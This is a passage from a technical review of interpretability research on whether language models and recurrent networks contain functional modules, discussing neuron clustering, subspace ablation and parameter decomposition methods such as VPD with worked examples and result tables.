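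The grouping of language tasks may depend on which tasks one chooses. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared five formal tasks, which involve the rules and forms of language, with five functional tasks, which involve using language, for example to reason. The subnetworks for the formal tasks overlapped little with those for the functional tasks and not especially strongly with one another, but they were similar in which tasks they could perform.

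### Skills traced to whole weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) came closer to the opposite view in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They examined Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters. They took 53 skills, such as planning, working memory and empathy, from the cognitive science literature and sorted them into four categories. They then used ChatGPT 3.5 to label the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets.

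Next they pruned each model separately for every dataset, using importance scores based on the slope and curvature of the loss, and recorded how much of each weight matrix survived. There are seven such matrices in every layer, four for attention and three for the feed-forward part. The paper calls each matrix a module, but this is only a name for a unit of the architecture. The strength of the link between skill $i$ and matrix $k$ is

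$$B_{ik}=\sum_j N_{ij}\,(1-|\Delta_j|)\,r_{jk}.$$

$N_{ij}$ is the number of questions in dataset $j$ that need the skill, $\Delta_j$ is the change in accuracy after pruning for that dataset, and $r_{jk}$ is the share of the matrix left after that pruning. Two skills are strongly connected if they have strong links to the same matrices, and two matrices are strongly connected if they have strong links to the same skills. This gives a network of skills and a network of matrices. Bhandari and colleagues divided both with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with a high $Q$.

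The groups of skills matched the four cognitive categories little better than chance. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for every model and pruning level tested. The groups of matrices did differ in their mix of skills, so the pruning reflected some differences between datasets.

To test whether these groups were useful, the team trained the models further on datasets that required the skills matched to a particular group of matrices. Updating only that group gave about the same accuracy as updating matrices of the same types one or two layers away, even though the weights in the matching group changed more. Updating all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. The team concluded that skills are distributed across the model and that training should not rely on fixed groups.

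This is good evidence against choosing matrices for training in this way, but weak evidence about where skills are located, because a neighbouring matrix might learn a task just as well as the one that originally carried it out. ChatGPT's labels also separate the skills poorly. If most questions that need reasoning also need working memory, those two skills will have nearly the same links to every matrix, however the model works. The poor match with the cognitive categories could therefore come from the labels rather than the models.

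A whole matrix is also too large a unit to reveal groups of neurons like those Han and colleagues found. Their three reasoning domains relied mostly on the same middle and late layers but used different neurons within them. One feed-forward matrix in a 7-billion-parameter Llama has about 45 million weights. If a skill depended on 0.1% of the neurons in a layer, pruning all of them instead of none would change the share of weights surviving in a feed-forward matrix by only 0.1 percentage points.

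### Grouping neurons without naming the tasks

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons without specifying tasks in advance. They ran 7,000 texts through Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then sorted the feed-forward neurons and the texts together into $K$ groups. Each group contains some neurons and the texts on which they are unusually active, and every neuron and text must belong to exactly one group.

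They measured a neuron's activity on a text by averaging its size over all the tokens, then rescaled it so that each neuron's average over all the texts was zero. The best division is the one with the highest value of

$$\mathcal{L}=\xi\times B,\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the average rescaled activity over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same group. $|U_k|$ and $|S_k|$ are the numbers of neurons and texts in group $k$, and their product is the group's size. $B$ keeps the groups from becoming very unequal in size. Two groups of size 50 give a $B$ of 50, while sizes of 99 and 1 give about 2. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering and moves each neuron in turn to the group where it raises $\mathcal{L}$ most. It then does the same with the texts, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes group.

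Its groups scored higher on $\mathcal{L}$ than those of five standard clustering methods, which is unsurprising because the other methods were not designed to maximise it. A more independent test represented each text by $K$ numbers, the average activity of each group of neurons. A simple classifier was then trained to predict from these numbers which of seven categories the text belonged to, including coding, mathematics, translation and writing. With the 7-billion-parameter model, one classifier was right 60.0% of the time with five groups, 75.4% with 10, 82.4% with 15 and 81.8% with 20, compared with 14% for guessing. But the best standard method reached 79.9% with 20 groups, so most of this information was available without the new objective.

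As $K$ grows, the groups become more specific. In the 3-billion-parameter model, increasing $K$ from 10 to 20 replaced a group for algorithmic programming with several narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. It also replaced a general writing group with groups for creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues see this as a hierarchy of functions inside the model. They may be right, but almost any clustering method produces narrower groups when the number of groups increases.

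The objective also does not indicate how many groups there really are. In the 7-billion-parameter model, $\mathcal{L}$ fell from 64.6 million at $K=5$ to 9.0 million at $K=20$, although $\xi$ more than doubled. The fall comes almost entirely from the groups being smaller. With four times as many groups, each has on average a quarter as many neurons and a quarter as many texts, making it one sixteenth of the size.

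The method creates part of the separation between groups. It assigns each neuron to at most one group, even if the neuron serves two functions equally. And since each neuron's rescaled activity averages zero, a neuron unusually active on its own group's texts must be less active than average on the rest. The algorithm saw no labels, but the researchers had kept only texts that fit exactly one category. The neurons in each group tend to be active together, but whether any group is a module remains unknown, because the researchers did not ablate any group or repeat the analysis on an untrained model.

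### From distinct neurons to a modular model

The studies disagree largely because their methods would give different results even on the same model. Han and colleagues looked at the few neurons that most affect the choice between two answers, in tasks they had already sorted into domains. Bhandari and colleagues averaged over millions of weights and used skills that overlap within a single question. Yu and colleagues assigned every neuron to a group, including neurons with no clear preference. Only the 46-task study tested by ablation whether its neurons affect the tasks, so it offers the strongest evidence for modules.

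Tasks can have different top neurons and still depend mostly on shared ones. For example, a model of 100,000 neurons might have 100 neurons specific to each task, each contributing one unit to the right answer, and another 20,000 that each contribute 0.02 units to every task. The top 0.1% of neurons for any two tasks would not overlap, but the shared neurons would supply 400 of the 500 units for each task, or 80%.

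Real models show some signs of this. The table gives results for larger and smaller selections of neurons. The overlaps are averages over the six models. The losses are in percentage points and are for Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Overlap expected by chance | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
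|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Tasks in the same domain overlap 5.4 times as much as tasks from different domains when 0.1% of neurons are selected, but only 1.4 times as much when 5% are. Han and colleagues note that larger sets are bound to overlap more, but this explains little of the change, since random sets of 5% would overlap by only 2.6%. Even at 0.1%, tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as random sets would.

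Increasing the share of neurons ablated from 0.1% to 5% adds about 25 points of damage within the domain and 15 points outside it. The top 0.1% do nine times as much damage to their own domain as to others. The neurons added after them do less than twice as much, but they account for more than half of the total damage within the domain. This division is rough because the effects of ablation don't simply add up, but it suggests that much of each ability depends on neurons that other domains also use.

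Comparing paired prompts also misses other neurons that tasks share. Anything the model does the same way for both prompts drops out of the score, as neuron A did, and this includes most of its reading of the question. The scores also cover only the last position before the answer, when the model has already done much of the reading. This would explain why zeroing the "language" neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance in other domains by only 0.7 points, although the model had to read words or symbols in every reasoning problem in the study. Those neurons help settle points of grammar and word meaning, but they can't be all that the model uses to understand language.

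The evidence is therefore much stronger for specialised neurons than for a modular model. Counting shared neurons cannot show whether two functions are separate, since both can use all the same neurons and still occupy separate directions in their combined activity. A stronger test of a module for physical reasoning would be to disable every feed-forward neuron outside the proposed set, except those needed to read the prompt, and check whether the model could still correctly output that a rubber duck floats.

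## Functions that share neurons but occupy separate directions

Suppose a layer has two neurons with values $x$ and $y$, and one function depends on their sum while another depends on their difference. Both functions use both neurons fully. If $x=3$ and $y=1$, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Setting $y$ to zero turns both into 3, so this ablation corrupts both functions, and setting $x$ to zero does the same. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that separate them:

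$$u=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}$$

Setting $u$ to zero and converting back gives $x=1$ and $y=-1$, so the sum is lost but the difference is still 2. Setting $v$ to zero loses the difference and keeps the sum, which makes this a double dissociation even though neither neuron in the layer is specialized.

Saha and colleagues argue that many searches for modules miss functions that share neurons but occupy separate directions. A function may depend on a subspace, a set of directions in a layer's activity, where each direction is a fixed combination of many neurons. The computation can therefore be modular even when single neurons respond to mixtures of functions, but researchers who find such mixtures conclude that it isn't.

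### Reordering, rotating and stretching

Saha and colleagues treat a layer's activity as a list $h$ of $D$ numbers, multiply it by a $D\times D$ matrix $Q$, and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh=(z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{rest}})$$

The block $z_A$ should contain what function A needs, $z_B$ what function B needs, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ everything else. Ablating the subspace for A means setting $z_A$ to zero, multiplying by $Q^{-1}$ to return to neuron activations, and running the rest of the network.

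*Finding Separable Modules in Neural Networks by Pruning and Clustering Their Weights* defines three levels of modularity by which transformations $Q$ can apply. Unit-level modularity only lets $Q$ reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. Orthogonal modularity allows any rotation. Linear modularity also lets $Q$ stretch and skew the axes, which is necessary to separate some functions. For example, if one function depends on $x$ and the other on $x+y$, their directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can put them on separate axes, but the skewed coordinates $(x,\,x+y)$ do. When $x=3$ and $y=1$, these coordinates are $(3,4)$. Setting the first to zero gives $x=0$ and $y=4$, which removes the first function's input and keeps the second's at 4.

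Training has to adjust $Q$ in small steps without breaking these rules. For a reordering, it starts with a table of positive numbers and repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. This gives a soft assignment of neurons to positions, and after training another algorithm picks the nearest true reordering. For a rotation, $Q$ is the matrix exponential $e^B$, where $B=A-A^\top$ and $A$ can be any matrix. The result is always a rotation. For the linear level, $Q=U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,V^\top$, which rotates the activity, stretches it by positive factors $\sigma$ and rotates it again.

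The condition number of $Q$ is its largest stretching factor divided by its smallest. Without a limit on it, removing part of the activity can make the activity much larger. Suppose the two blocks correspond to the nearly parallel directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.01)$, which give $Q$ a condition number of about 200. The activity $(0,0.01)$ is the second direction minus the first. Removing the component along the first direction leaves $(1,0.01)$, which is 100 times as large as the original activity.

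Searching for $Q$ would be meaningless if $Q$ could be non-linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm for its task. In the paper's experiments, non-linear maps matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for choosing the right one of two names, with 100% accuracy. In the 410-million-parameter model tracked through training, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

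### Recurrent networks that perform many tasks

The strongest evidence comes from recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks from neuroscience and compared two of the tasks that need different computations. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. The researchers trained $Q$ together with linear readouts so that $z_A$ would be enough to predict the right outputs for task A, and $z_B$ for task B.

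They then ablated each subspace at every time step and measured accuracy on 500 new trials per task. Their double-dissociation index is

$$\text{DDI}=\max\big(0,\;\min(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)-\max(\delta_A,\delta_B)\big).$$

$\Delta_A$ is the accuracy lost on task A when its own subspace is missing, and $\delta_A$ is the accuracy lost when the other subspace is missing. The index subtracts the larger of the two side effects ($\delta$) from the smaller of the two intended effects ($\Delta$).

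Some networks used the softplus activation function, which keeps every neuron's value positive. In these networks, 74% of neurons were specialized, meaning that their activity varied at least three times as much in one of the two tasks as in the other. Ablating sets of neurons chosen this way gave an index of 0.59, and rotation raised it to 0.73. A network that responded in random directions would be right 20% of the time, so 0.73 is close to the highest index expected if ablation reduced the network to guessing. The linear map scored only 0.70, even though it can do everything a rotation can, so the search evidently doesn't always find the best map.

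Other networks used tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1, and only 30% of their neurons were specialized. Choosing neurons by their specialization gave an index of 0.00, and the best reordering that training found gave 0.08. Rotation gave 0.37 and the linear map gave 0.47, so these networks contain separable parts, but the separation is much less complete than in the softplus networks.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, had already concluded that tanh networks contain clusters that don't align with neurons. They trained networks on 15 tasks and compared the stages of those tasks by which neurons' activity varied during each one. Tanh networks grouped the stages much as networks whose neurons have only positive activations did, and trained networks were more similar to each other than to untrained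 networks.

Their explanation is that computations that might interfere need perpendicular subspaces. Two patterns of activity $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular when $\sum_i a_i b_i=0$. If activity can't be negative, the terms can't cancel, so each must be zero and no neuron can be active in both patterns. If activity can be negative, patterns such as $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular even though they share both neurons. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) supports this with theory and experiments. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), networks that had to report an object's identity and location developed two separate populations of neurons when activity could not be negative and training penalized large weights and activity. Without those constraints, each neuron responded to both identity and location. The activation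 function can therefore determine whether an analysis of neurons finds modules, even when the network's computations are equally separate.

In a different task, even rotation fails. The network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue tells it which one to report. Across ten tanh networks, reordering and rotation gave an index near zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions, while the linear map reached 0.277 with 15 dimensions for each function. One set of ablations gave these accuracies, in per cent:

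| Subspace removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| The rest | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger side effect is 3.6, which gives an index of 0.278. This is a strong result, because with only two possible answers, guessing limits the index to about 0.37. But removing the remaining directions lowers the score on each task by about 15 points, so the network also depends on activity that belongs to neither module.

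### Content and style, syntax and semantics

For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues used pairs of examples that share one property and differ in another. They redrew photographs in the styles of many paintings, then trained $Q$ to place images of the same scene close together in one block and images in the same style close together in the other. They tested $Q$ on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image, they counted how many of its 99 nearest neighbours in each block shared its scene or its style.

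They did the same for syntax, using sentences with the same grammatical template but different words, and for semantics, using paraphrases. The table gives results for the vision transformer Swin-Base and for GPT-2 XL.

| What $Q$ may do | Same-style neighbours, style block ÷ content block | Same-content neighbours, content block ÷ style block | Syntax score | Semantics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
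| Reorder | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotate | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Stretch and skew | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

A syntax score of 0.95 means that the semantic block found the sentence with the right grammar only about 5% as often as the syntactic block did. The pattern was similar in most of the other models, but not in the ResNets, where both image ratios stayed below 1.3 even with the linear map. The semantic result is less surprising because paraphrases often share words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge.

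The paper's abstract attributes these results to subspace ablation, but the researchers removed nothing from the vision or language models. Retrieval shows where information is but not whether the model depends on it. In the researchers' motion and colour networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence well ($R^2=0.77$), and another did the same for colour (0.76), yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues identify the missing test, which is to remove the content subspace and check whether the model can still judge texture but can no longer recognize objects.

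Stretching also makes the retrieval test easier to pass. Some of the vision maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. A map like that can magnify a faint trace of style until it dominates the distances between images, even though the trace might have almost no influence on the model's later layers.

### What a failed search among neurons can show

Modules can share neurons but occupy separate directions, so a module doesn't have to be a set of neurons. Clustering or masking neurons can only find sets of neurons. Masks over weights are finer, but each weight still connects one particular neuron to another, so these masks are also tied to the neuron axes.

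If the next layer copies $x$ and $y$ through two weights of 1, a mask can't remove the sum $x+y$ and keep the difference $x-y$. It can delete either weight, but the remaining $x$ or $y$ still mixes the sum with the difference. To keep only the difference, the layer would have to compute $(x-y)/2$ and $(y-x)/2$. This takes four weights of ½ and −½, which a mask can't create.

A search along the neuron axes will therefore fail if the network has no modules or if its modules lie at an angle to those axes, and the failure does little to show which is the case. This weakens several of the negative results about ordinary networks, such as Hod and colleagues' finding that removing clusters of neurons harmed all image classes fairly evenly, and Michaud and colleagues' failure to find a distinct set of Python neurons. The positive results are unaffected, because a set of neurons that passes a double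 dissociation is a module on any choice of axes.

The argument is weaker where the neuron axes have a special role. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activity before applying the function generally changes what the network computes. Failing to find modules among a transformer's feed-forward neurons is therefore stronger evidence against modularity than failing to find them in the activity passed between layers, where no such function applies. A method that splits weights into components not tied to neurons avoids having to assign whole neurons to modules.

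### Whether the network uses the separation

A map trained to separate two functions might also succeed by using directions that the network normally doesn't. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how this happens when researchers copy part of a model's activity from one input to another. The direction can combine a disconnected part, which carries the information but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't vary with the information. They trained a direction that seemed to carry the positions of names in a sentence, in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied.

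The same thing can happen with ablation. Suppose neuron 1 has the value 4 during task A and zero during task B, but nothing later in the network uses it. Neuron 2 affects the output but is zero during both tasks. Removing the component along $(1,1)$ changes the activity on task A from $(4,0)$ to $(2,-2)$, which disturbs the output on that task but not on task B. The ablation looks selective for task A, but setting both neurons to zero would not change the output on either task.

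A common warning sign is that replacing part of a model's internal state changes its answer more than replacing all of it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B judge film reviews and replaced its last internal state, a list of 896 numbers, with the one from a review of the opposite opinion. Replacing the state along only one trained direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state. That direction had been trained to produce the opposite answer. When they instead trained it to match the effect of the whole replacement, changing nothing else, most of the excess disappeared.

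The maps for the recurrent networks are less prone to this problem because they were trained to contain task information, not to cause damage. This protects them only partly, because Saha and colleagues saved the version of each map with the largest estimated accuracy losses, and their linear scores for the 11-task networks are the best across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried.

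The controls show that a flexible map alone isn't enough. Testing on new trials rules out maps that only fit their training trials. In the motion and colour networks, maps trained on the true answers had an average index of 0.261 in this set of runs, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Random maps with the same stretching factors averaged 0.0009, and none of the 100 tried on each network matched the trained map. The method also failed, as it should, on pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, where the index never exceeded 0.052.

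None of these controls would detect the dormant neuron, because a map would find the information in neuron 1 only if it were fitted to the true answers. One way to avoid this problem is to choose subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, as *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does. In the example, the activity's components along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are always equal, so each perfectly predicts the other, and this method would reject the division.

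Saha and colleagues don't report retrieval results for untrained networks, which would be an informative control because colours and textures may be partly separable from the layout of a scene before a vision model has learned anything. Shuffling the content and style labels reduced the ratios for Swin-Base to about 1, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because shuffled labels leave no consistent property for a map to find in any network. The recurrent networks can't do the tasks before training, so a better check for them would be to swap one subspace's activity between two trials of the same task. If the network uses that subspace, its answer should move towards the other trial's answer, but no further than when the whole state is swapped.

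## Splitting the weights themselves into components

A mask can't separate the sum and difference of $x$ and $y$ in a layer that copies both values, but splitting the layer's weight matrix into two matrices that add up to it can:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

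If $x=3$ and $y=1$, the first matrix outputs $(2,2)$ and the second outputs $(1,-1)$, which add up to $(3,1)$. Deleting the first matrix reduces the sum of the two output values to 0 and leaves their difference at 2. Neither matrix is a group of the original weights, since each of those weights is divided equally between the two.

Parameter decomposition applies this idea to whole networks. Researchers look for several full-size sets of weights, called parameter components, that add up to the network's actual weights, rather than sorting the weights into groups. They then test which components they can remove together on a given input without changing the output. For example, a model processing a sentence about a princess presumably doesn't need the weights it uses to close brackets in computer code. A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the result depends heavily on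 the other constraints on the components.

### From attributions to adversarial removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate every component's importance, then runs the network with only the few most important components. Training pushes this reduced network to give the same output as the original, and pushes the components to be simple and to add up to the original weights.

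*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three drawbacks of this method. Every component took as much memory as the whole network. The method worked only within a narrow range of settings, and researchers had to decide in advance how many components the network should use for each input. It also relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a part is removed.

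Their own method splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form $U_cV_c^\top$. Each subcomponent has rank one, so it reads a single direction $V_c$ in the layer's input and writes a single direction $U_c$ to the layer's output. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one subcomponent of it takes only 3,840 numbers to store. The method can handle superposition because there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

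A later method trains small networks to predict which subcomponents each input needs, rather than relying on gradients. It then removes random amounts of the other subcomponents and checks whether the output stays the same. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks tested, including two that the earlier method could hardly handle.

Removing pieces at random was too weak a test for language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) showed that a deliberate search could find supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the output worse than random. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also trains against these worst cases and was the first to decompose a complete language model.

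### Which pieces an input needs

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^\top+\Delta$$

The remainder $\Delta$ ensures that the parts add up to the original weights. It need not have rank one, so it could hide a complicated computation. To prevent this, training penalises its size and requires the model to work with any amount of it removed.

A second network, trained together with the subcomponents, takes in the original model's activity. For every position in a text, it gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means that none of it can be removed. To test these predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by

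$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If $g=1$, the multiplier is always 1. If $g=0.4$, it can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and if $g=0$, anything from 0 to 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0. Ideally, the output would stay the same for every possible combination of $r$ values.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses some samples with random values of $r$ and others in which an optimisation procedure adjusts $r$ to change the model's output as much as possible. KL divergence measures this change. It is 0 when the altered model gives every possible next token the same probability as the original, and grows as the probabilities differ more.

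The full loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The first two terms are the divergences under adversarial and random removal. The third sums $g^p$ over all subcomponents and positions. Without it, the second network could keep both divergences low by assigning high importance to every subcomponent. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which gradually turns a penalty that is easy to optimise into something closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. The last term is the mean square of the remainder's entries.

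The fourth term deals with unrelated circuits that merge into one subcomponent. Suppose circuit A reads direction $a$, circuit B reads direction $b$, and both write to direction $u$. Their weights are $ua^\top$ and $ub^\top$, and the sum $u(a+b)^\top$ still has rank one, so a single subcomponent can hold both circuits. The importance penalty does not separate them, because merging leaves the total importance unchanged. If the model needs A at 100 positions and B at another 100, the merged subcomponent is important 200 times, and two separate subcomponents would be important 100 times each.

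Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. Some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed strongly along the reading direction or strongly against it. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than frequency of use. The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important at $n$ positions in a batch is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. In the example, this expression is about 1,530 for the merged piece and 1,332 in total for the two separate ones, so splitting the merged piece lowers the loss. They give a theoretical reason for the logarithm, but they chose the formula largely by trial and don't claim it is the best one.

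### Why every combination has to be removable

Checking the output only after removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be much easier, but a decomposition could pass that test without containing any information about the network. For each training text, one could invent a set of weights that gives the right output on that text and count it as important only there. One more set, never important, would make the sum equal the network's real weights. This decomposition would be a lookup table, but keeping only the important set would still give the right output on every training text.

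When any combination is allowed, a set created for one text will sometimes stay in place during another and spoil the output. This stricter rule also counts both weights in a cancelling pair as important.

If one set of components accounts for the model's output on one text and a second set accounts for its output on another, the union of the two sets should account for both. Explanations of single predictions could then be combined to explain a whole ability, which is necessary for finding modules.

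The rule also discourages dividing one mechanism into ever narrower pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they tested for comparison, which use many rarely active units to imitate a layer, the number of units in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

Complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. In superposition, the circuits that an input doesn't need still add a little noise, most of which cancels out. An unrestricted search could remove only the circuits with negative noise and let the positive noise add up. For their evaluations, the researchers therefore use the same values of $r$ for a whole batch of texts, which limits the search to flaws that many texts share.

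### Decomposing a small language model

The main test used a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. Bushnaq and colleagues left its word representations alone and decomposed the other 24 weight matrices, which together have about 28 million weights. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were active at each position.

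The table shows how well the model predicts text when only parts of it remain. Cross-entropy is the average loss on the next token.

| What remains of the model | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents after random partial removal | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
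| Subcomponents scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" compares the reduced model with earlier stages of the original. A value of 11.8% means that the reduced model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training, or roughly 12,000 of 100,000 steps. This measure makes small losses in performance look large because a model improves fastest at the beginning of training. The same reduction raises perplexity only from about 15 to 19, and a difference of 0.01 in cross-entropy corresponds to almost 18% of the training.

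The range from 8% to 27% is still respectable for replacing nearly the whole model. The only comparable published figure the researchers found was 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, though comparisons between such different models are rough. But the 8% to 27% range also means that the pieces labelled important don't account for much of what the model gained later in training.

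Adversarial removal is a bigger problem. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations of pieces to remove, 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing the wrong combination of "unneeded" pieces can leave the model far worse than guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is enough for explanations of separate inputs to combine reliably.

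Many individual subcomponents are easy to interpret. One in the second layer's attention responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another responds to "it". Most attention subcomponents are spread over several heads. For example, removing one subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended strongly to them. A search that treats each head as a unit would split this behaviour across several units.

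### From subcomponents to components

A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, whereas a complete mechanism may run through several. To assemble subcomponents into parameter components, Bushnaq and colleagues look for the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the model uses. If there are $k$ groups, the cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of positions at which any member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the group's number of subcomponents. Each use of a group takes $\log_2k$ bits to name the group and an amount proportional to $r_i$ to describe its contents. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the contents count.

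With 1,024 groups, naming one costs 10 bits. Suppose two subcomponents are each important at 100 positions. Kept apart, they cost $200(10+\alpha)$. If they are always important together, merging them lowers this to $100(10+2\alpha)$, which saves 1,000 bits. If they coincide at only 50 positions, the merged group is in use at 150 positions and costs $150(10+2\alpha)$, so merging is worthwhile only if $\alpha$ is below 5. (This ignores the tiny saving from having one group fewer.)

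The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, usually choosing one of the few merges that give the shortest description. It continues until a single group remains, then returns to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

The researchers seldom used the resulting groups because the subcomponents already made sense individually. One group they did use joined subcomponents from the second and third layers that respond to opening angle brackets. They didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully. The algorithm also only counts subcomponents that are important at the same position, so it can miss mechanisms in which attention connects different words. Without reliable grouping, VPD produces a list of small parts, and most of the work of finding modules that span several layers remains.

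### How the model chooses "her"

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find what produces this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importance values for them. The only requirement was that "her" stay likely when subcomponents were removed randomly or adversarially. This left 150 subcomponents, and they used slopes to estimate how strongly each one directly affected later ones.

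The two strongest influences on the output come from separate pathways. In one, pieces of the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the fourth layer passes the noun's female gender to the position of "lost". Removing the last piece of this pathway from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

For "The prince lost his crown", 95 of the 150 subcomponents reappeared at the same positions, including the pathway from the verb but not the pathway that carries femaleness. The femaleness pathway contains a first-layer subcomponent that responds to women's names but also to other text, perhaps mostly scientific, so the frequency penalty may not have separated every merged circuit.

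The team then repeated the search with ordinary masking, without random or adversarial removal. Only six subcomponents remained, almost exactly the main parts of the two pathways, and they raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. But when the adversarial search could restore the deleted subcomponents by any amount, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger set. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six are sufficient for the answer but far from a full account of how the model reaches it. They expect the same problem in much of the research that uses masks to find subnetworks.

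In a second example, only the adversarial test matched the full model's behavior. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant outputs of the second layer's attention from the full model lowered this to 0.015. Removing them from the set of subcomponents found for this prediction lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial removal but left it at about 1 under ordinary masking. Although it covers only one prompt, this result counts against the objection that the adversarial test overstates how many subcomponents are needed because many of the 150 may only be there to withstand artificial interference.

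Ablation in the bracket example was also fairly selective. Removing two feed-forward subcomponents from the full model reduced the probability of ">" to 0.046 and shifted the model towards other closing symbols, so it still predicted that something would close, but not which symbol would close it.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

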